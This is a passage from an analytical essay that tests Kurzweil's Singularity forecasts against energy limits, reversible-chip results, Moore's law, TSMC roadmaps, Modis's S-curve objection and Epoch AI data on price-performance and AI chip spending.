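At the same efficiency limit, computers would need only 21 gigawatts to match Kurzweil's estimate of 10²⁶ cps for all human brains combined. That is less than half of what data centres drew in 2024. With thirty terawatts, they could reach about 1,400 times that capacity. So energy is a serious obstacle to the billionfold margin by which Kurzweil defines the Singularity, but not to machines that match or greatly exceed humanity's total computing capacity as he measures it.

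### Reversible chips so far

A chip built from reversible gates saves energy only if its circuits also recover the electrical charge they use. An ordinary circuit abruptly connects a transistor of capacitance C to the full voltage V, which turns ½CV² into heat however good the wires are. If the voltage instead rises steadily over a time t, the current is CV/t, and a resistance R turns only (RC/t) × CV² into heat. Taking twice as long halves the loss. Engineers call this gradual charging adiabatic switching. The power supply then has to take the charge back and store it until the next cycle.

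A circuit needs reversible gates to recover its charge, because it can return the charge only by undoing the computation that put it there. *RENESIS* (2026) presents a tool for converting ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones. The conversion involves a trade-off between the energy recovered and the extra wiring and steps. *RENESIS* also states that losing a bit in such circuits dissipates the full switching energy, which is thousands of times Landauer's limit. Correcting errors on real hardware would therefore use far more energy than the calculation for the cold computer assumes.

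The most advanced chip so far is Ice River, from the London company Vaire Computing. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30 per cent less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, a scientist at Vaire, says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip energy-recycling power supply. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that it runs at 500 megahertz and that an adder circuit improved on ordinary energy use by a factor of 1.41, which agrees with the 30 per cent saving. The factor was 1.77 for a simpler array of capacitors. Before the test, the company's simulations had predicted that half the energy would be recycled, as Clarke reported in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*.

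A factor of 1.41 is half a doubling, or about sixteen months of progress at the recent rate. The test shows that the principle works on a real chip, but the saving is small, and the circuits were deliberately simple. Vaire's chips were still a proof of concept in 2026, according to Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*. The company hopes to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028.

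About a dozen earlier research programmes made adiabatic test chips, and many worked as planned, but none led to a commercial product, according to DeBenedictis (2026) in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*. He attributes this to the inductors, the coils that store the returning energy, because they waste too much of it. A reversible chip still needs roughly as much power flowing through it as an ordinary one, and it saves energy by sending most of that power back. DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors. A single layer would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer, but a large AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers. He nevertheless told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

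The website FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones. A current transistor uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, so that gain would reduce the energy to about nine times Landauer's limit. Kurzweil's target would still need 2,500 terawatts, even if each calculation took only one transistor operation. Meeting the target with thirty terawatts would require each calculation to use no more than a tenth of Landauer's limit.

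Slowing the chips further would save more energy but require more hardware. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that many slow reversible chips working in parallel can do the work of a few fast ones with less energy, which suits AI because its computations divide easily among processors. By the formula for adiabatic switching, running chips a thousand times slower cuts the energy per operation a thousandfold, but the same work then takes a thousand times as many chips, so each chip's price-performance is a thousand times worse. Reversible computing can keep Kurzweil's date achievable only if chips also become cheap enough to use in such numbers.

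## Moore's law and the technologies meant to succeed it

Kurzweil also claims that a new technology takes over whenever an old one nears its limit, as has happened through five paradigms, from electromechanical machines to integrated circuits. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes much as they later shrank transistors. When they could shrink the tubes no further, transistors took over and price-performance kept rising. If the pattern holds, another technology will succeed integrated circuits when Moore's law ends, and price-performance will continue to rise.

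### Modis's objection

Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster who had reviewed Kurzweil's book for a journal in 2005, argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that all natural growth follows S-curves, including growth through a succession of technologies. He accepted that a new S-curve can start where an old one ends, but expected a slow period in between, about as long as the period of fast growth. He also argued that the small curves add up to a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. He predicted a lull of about twenty years for microchips, with new growth perhaps starting around 2030.

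Modis also estimated how much growth was left. Kurzweil writes of the "knee" of an exponential curve, where growth starts to look dramatic. An exponential has no such point, as Kurzweil had conceded to Kelly, so Modis defined the knee as the moment when growth begins to affect society seriously. He placed it at 7 per cent of the ceiling for US oil production, 8 per cent for world population and about 12.5 per cent for Moore's law. From the lowest figure he concluded that a quantity at its knee can grow at most about fourteenfold.

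Modis's argument about Moore's law is circular because he assumed the ceiling he was trying to find. He used Gordon Moore's own expectation of three more chip generations, which allows at most 2³ = 8 times as many transistors, so the current number had to be at least an eighth of the ceiling.

His oil example turned out to support both men. US output peaked in 1970 at about 9.6 million barrels a day and fell to 5 million by 2008. Fracking and horizontal drilling then raised it to more than 13 million by 2024. A new technology took over, as Kurzweil would expect, but only after nearly forty years of decline.

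In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil said that his book had already explained that each paradigm follows an S-curve but the trend across paradigms does not. He objected that transistor counts describe a single paradigm, whereas price-performance "has not shown any slow down". He dismissed the larger S-curve as irrelevant and wrote that physics still allowed a trillions-fold improvement. But a distant physical limit does not rule out a long gap between paradigms, and Kurzweil did not explain why the next gap should be short.

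Modis's own forecasts have mostly failed. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold from its 2012 level. Nvidia's largest chip that year had 7.1 billion, and each of the two pieces of silicon in its B200 of 2024 has 104 billion, nearly fifteen times as many. Doubling every two years would have given 64 times as many. He also expected internet use to level off at 72 per cent of Americans and 67 per cent of people in the European Union, but it now exceeds 90 per cent in both. The research group Epoch AI found that Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, well beyond a fourteenfold limit. His forecast of a lull fits transistor density better, since its growth has slowed sharply.

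### What four handovers can prove

Kurzweil's five computing paradigms give only four transitions from one to the next. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to turn a run of successes into a probability, puts the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n attempts. After four successful transitions, the chance of a fifth is therefore 5/6, or 83 per cent. The rule assumes that all transitions are alike and that we have no other information about the next one. Even under those assumptions, 83 per cent is the chance that a successor arrives at all, whether or not it arrives on time.

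Selection is also a problem. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted, and noted that he had joined five different technologies into one trend. A pessimist could do the same with Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. If each handover from one technology to the next had an even chance of success, about one field in sixteen would still manage four in a row, so anyone who searched many fields for the longest run would probably find one like computing's.

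Kurzweil can answer that price-performance kept rising after he published his forecast, and that his choice of past data cannot explain this later growth. But all of it came from integrated circuits, his fifth paradigm. It shows that this paradigm could still improve a great deal, and does not test whether a sixth will follow.

Past successors were also invented years before the older technology reached its limits. Engineers had transistors in 1947 and integrated circuits in 1958. To judge whether growth in computing will continue, it is therefore more useful to know whether a replacement for silicon chips already works than to count past transitions.

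### The slow end of Moore's law

In 1965 Moore predicted a doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. He titled a 2003 talk "No Exponential Is Forever: But 'Forever' Can Be Delayed!" According to Modis, in 1995 Moore expected five more chip generations, and some years later he still expected three more. Kurzweil took his end date for Moore's law, 2022, from Intel.

The industry's joint plan for future chips, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, ended first, in 2016, after 25 years. John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford, explained in a January 2026 lecture at the university, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, that the task had become too hard.

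In September 2022 the heads of two chip companies disagreed in public about whether Moore's law still held. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, defending the price of new graphics cards, said it was dead. Days later Intel's Pat Gelsinger said it was alive and well, and that Intel aimed to fit a trillion transistors into one package by 2030. Huang meant that silicon wafers had become much more expensive, so customers could no longer expect twice the performance for the same money. Gelsinger was counting the transistors in a package, which can hold many chips. Adding chips raises that count without making any transistor smaller or cheaper.

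The plans of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, show how much the shrinking has slowed. The company began volume production of its 2-nanometre process, N2, in late 2025, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution*. TrendForce (2026) reported that the next major generation, A14, should fit nearly 20 per cent more logic into the same area when production starts in 2028. A13 will follow in 2029 and will take up 6 per cent less area than A14, according to TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*. Together these steps would raise density by about 28 per cent in roughly four years, and at that rate doubling it would take about a decade.

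TSMC (2026) plans to introduce N2U, a refinement of its 2-nanometre process, in 2028, but it improves density by only 2 to 3 per cent. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), another process, A16, has been delayed to 2027, and the company has no plans to use the newest lithography machines, which print finer patterns, before 2030. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new generation, build the capacity and reach full production, TrendForce reported.

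With gains this small, transistors may not get cheaper. If an A14 wafer costs 20 per cent more than an N2 wafer, the higher density does not lower the cost per transistor. On-chip memory is shrinking even more slowly than logic, as Hennessy noted in his Stanford lecture. Kurzweil was therefore about right that the fifth paradigm would falter in the early 2020s.

### The sixth paradigm

Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next. In a passage headed "Nanotubes Are Still the Best Bet", he favoured building them from carbon nanotubes, cylinders of carbon about a nanometre wide that can work as transistors. Researchers at MIT built a working nanotube processor in 2019, but it had only about 14,000 transistors, while Nvidia's B200, a silicon chip, has 208 billion.

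Three-dimensional chips did arrive, mainly in memory. Manufacturers now stack memory chips and place the stacks beside the processor. Hennessy said in a Stanford lecture that stacked memory has fifteen times the data rate per channel of ordinary memory and uses a quarter of the energy per access, though it responds no faster. Google's second-generation AI processor, or TPU, had 16 gigabytes of this memory, and the seventh generation has 192. TSMC also stacks processor chips on one another.

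Stacking finished chips does not make transistors cheaper, because eight layers still need eight chips. Kurzweil hoped molecular circuits would assemble themselves, which could have made extra layers almost free. Hennessy considers it impractical to build layers within a single chip because of the manufacturing steps involved. He also lists cooling, connections and reliability as problems for denser stacks.

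Specialised processors did more to keep price-performance rising. In an ordinary processor, handling one instruction takes 20 to 40 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but adding two 8-bit numbers takes only 0.03, so nearly all the energy goes on overhead. AI chips spread that overhead by using one instruction to start thousands of multiplications, and they pass numbers directly from one multiplier to the next. Control circuits fill 30 per cent of an Intel processor core but only 2 per cent of the second-generation TPU. The seventh-generation TPU has 50 times the second's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

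Designers can make this saving only once, because when control takes up 2 per cent of a chip, removing that too would barely help. Hennessy concluded that the easy gains from specialised chips were "largely harvested". Stacking and specialisation have extended the silicon paradigm, and no successor is yet close to replacing it.

### Testing the price-performance forecast

Kurzweil can reasonably say that the label matters less than how much computation a dollar buys. On that measure he made a precise forecast. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he fitted this curve to twentieth-century machines:

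cps for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4ⁿ − 11), where n is the number of centuries since 1900.

The exponent grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking, from about fourteen months in 2005 to eleven in 2023. The curve reaches 10¹⁶ cps, Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain, around 2023 and 10²⁶ cps around 2049, a few years later than the date in his main text.

The best machine of 2023 fell well short of Kurzweil's forecast. The appendix to *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, lists the record holders from a German computer of 1939 to Google's TPU v5e, according to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025). In Bessemer Venture Partners' interview *AI escape velocity*, Kurzweil said the Google machine performs 130 billion calculations per second for each dollar. That is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, about 1/77 of the forecast, or about 1/50 after adjusting for inflation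 since 2005.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil writes that "we have kept on schedule". The calculated growth in price-performance depends heavily on which 2005 machine is used for comparison.

| Starting point in 2005 | cps for $1,000 | Growth by 2023 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PC | 10⁹ | 130,000-fold | 13 months |
| Best machine, from Kurzweil's 2024 figures | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 11,200-fold | 16 months |
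| Curve in the 2005 appendix | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2,700-fold | 19 months |

The first row compares an ordinary PC with the best AI chip of 2023, which makes growth look faster, at close to one doubling a year. The second compares the best machines at both dates, and its doubling time of sixteen months matches the one Kurzweil gives in the new book. That is very fast, but slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2005, and growth has not accelerated. In the Bessemer interview he described a straight line on a logarithmic chart, with the same rate of growth every year for eighty years, whereas the 2005 curve bends upwards.

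That difference delays the Singularity by decades. If price-performance doubles every sixteen months from its 2023 level, $1,000 will buy about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ cps in 2045 and will not buy 10²⁶ cps until around 2076. A trillion dollars would buy about 10²⁸ cps in 2045, which is a hundred times Kurzweil's estimate for all human brains but about one ten-millionth of his target for that spending.

All these figures depend on what counts as a calculation and as a price. In his TED talk *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) added a new Nvidia chip at half a trillion, nearly four times the Google figure. Precision matters as much, since a chip can do many more calculations per second on short numbers than on long ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to specialised 16-bit circuits made chips about ten times faster. AI can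 use such short numbers, but many scientific calculations can't, and designers can't keep shortening them forever.

Price-performance is also uncertain for rented machines. To convert an hourly fee into a price, analysts have to choose how many hours of rental count as owning the machine, and doubling the hours halves the price-performance. Renting can also cost far more than buying. AI Impacts found that cloud computing cost about a hundred times as much as other forms of computing in 2015.

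Epoch AI avoids some of these problems by averaging over the chips that companies actually bought and by multiplying each chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. It found that performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. Growth was nearly flat until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's 2023 study had found a doubling time of 2.1 years for AI chips. In 2017, AI Impacts found one of 3.7 years using a different measure.

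In Epoch AI's 2025 figures, Google's TPU v6e is the best value, at 4.5 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit calculations per second for $1,000. Kurzweil's curve gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for that year, about 110 times as much. This comparison understates the gap, because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Epoch AI's prices for Nvidia chips include Nvidia's large profit margin.

### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets

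Interest in faster computers has so far grown, whereas Modis expected people to lose interest long before computers reached physical limits, as drivers did with ever faster cars. AI computing has grown much faster than price-performance because companies are spending far more on it. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly figures, in constant 2025 dollars, separates the growth due to higher spending from the growth due to better price-performance.

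| Year | Spending on AI chips | Performance per dollar (2023 = 1) | Total performance bought (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 2.3 | 12 |

Spending rose fivefold in two years, while performance per dollar slightly more than doubled. Measured in doublings, spending accounted for about 65 per cent of the growth in total computing power. Its share fell from about 85 per cent in 2024 to 43 per cent in 2025, when the Blackwell chips arrived.

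The largest machines show the same pattern over a longer period. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and reports that performance doubled every nine months and hardware cost doubled every year. At those rates, performance doubles four times in three years and cost doubles three times, so three of every four doublings in performance came from higher spending. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and cost $7 billion.

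Spending on chips cannot outgrow the economy for long. The $196 billion spent in 2025 was about 0.17 per cent of the world's output of roughly $117 trillion. If spending doubled every year, it would exceed that output within about ten years. This is a limit of the kind Malthus described, and it is much closer than any physical limit. Once budgets grow only as fast as the economy, growth in AI computing will depend almost entirely on cheaper chips.

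Kurzweil's own model implies that chips would get cheaper more slowly if spending on computing leveled off. When the 2005 appendix adds spending, N, its equation for knowledge, W, becomes dW/dt = cNW. If N levels off, W still grows exponentially, but without the acceleration that the 2045 date requires.

A larger budget could not make up the shortfall either. Kurzweil's calculation assumes a budget of a trillion dollars a year, which he believed the world was already spending on computation in 2005. If price-performance keeps doubling every sixteen months, reaching 10³⁵ cps in 2045 would cost about 8 × 10¹⁸ dollars, or about 70,000 times the world's output in 2025.
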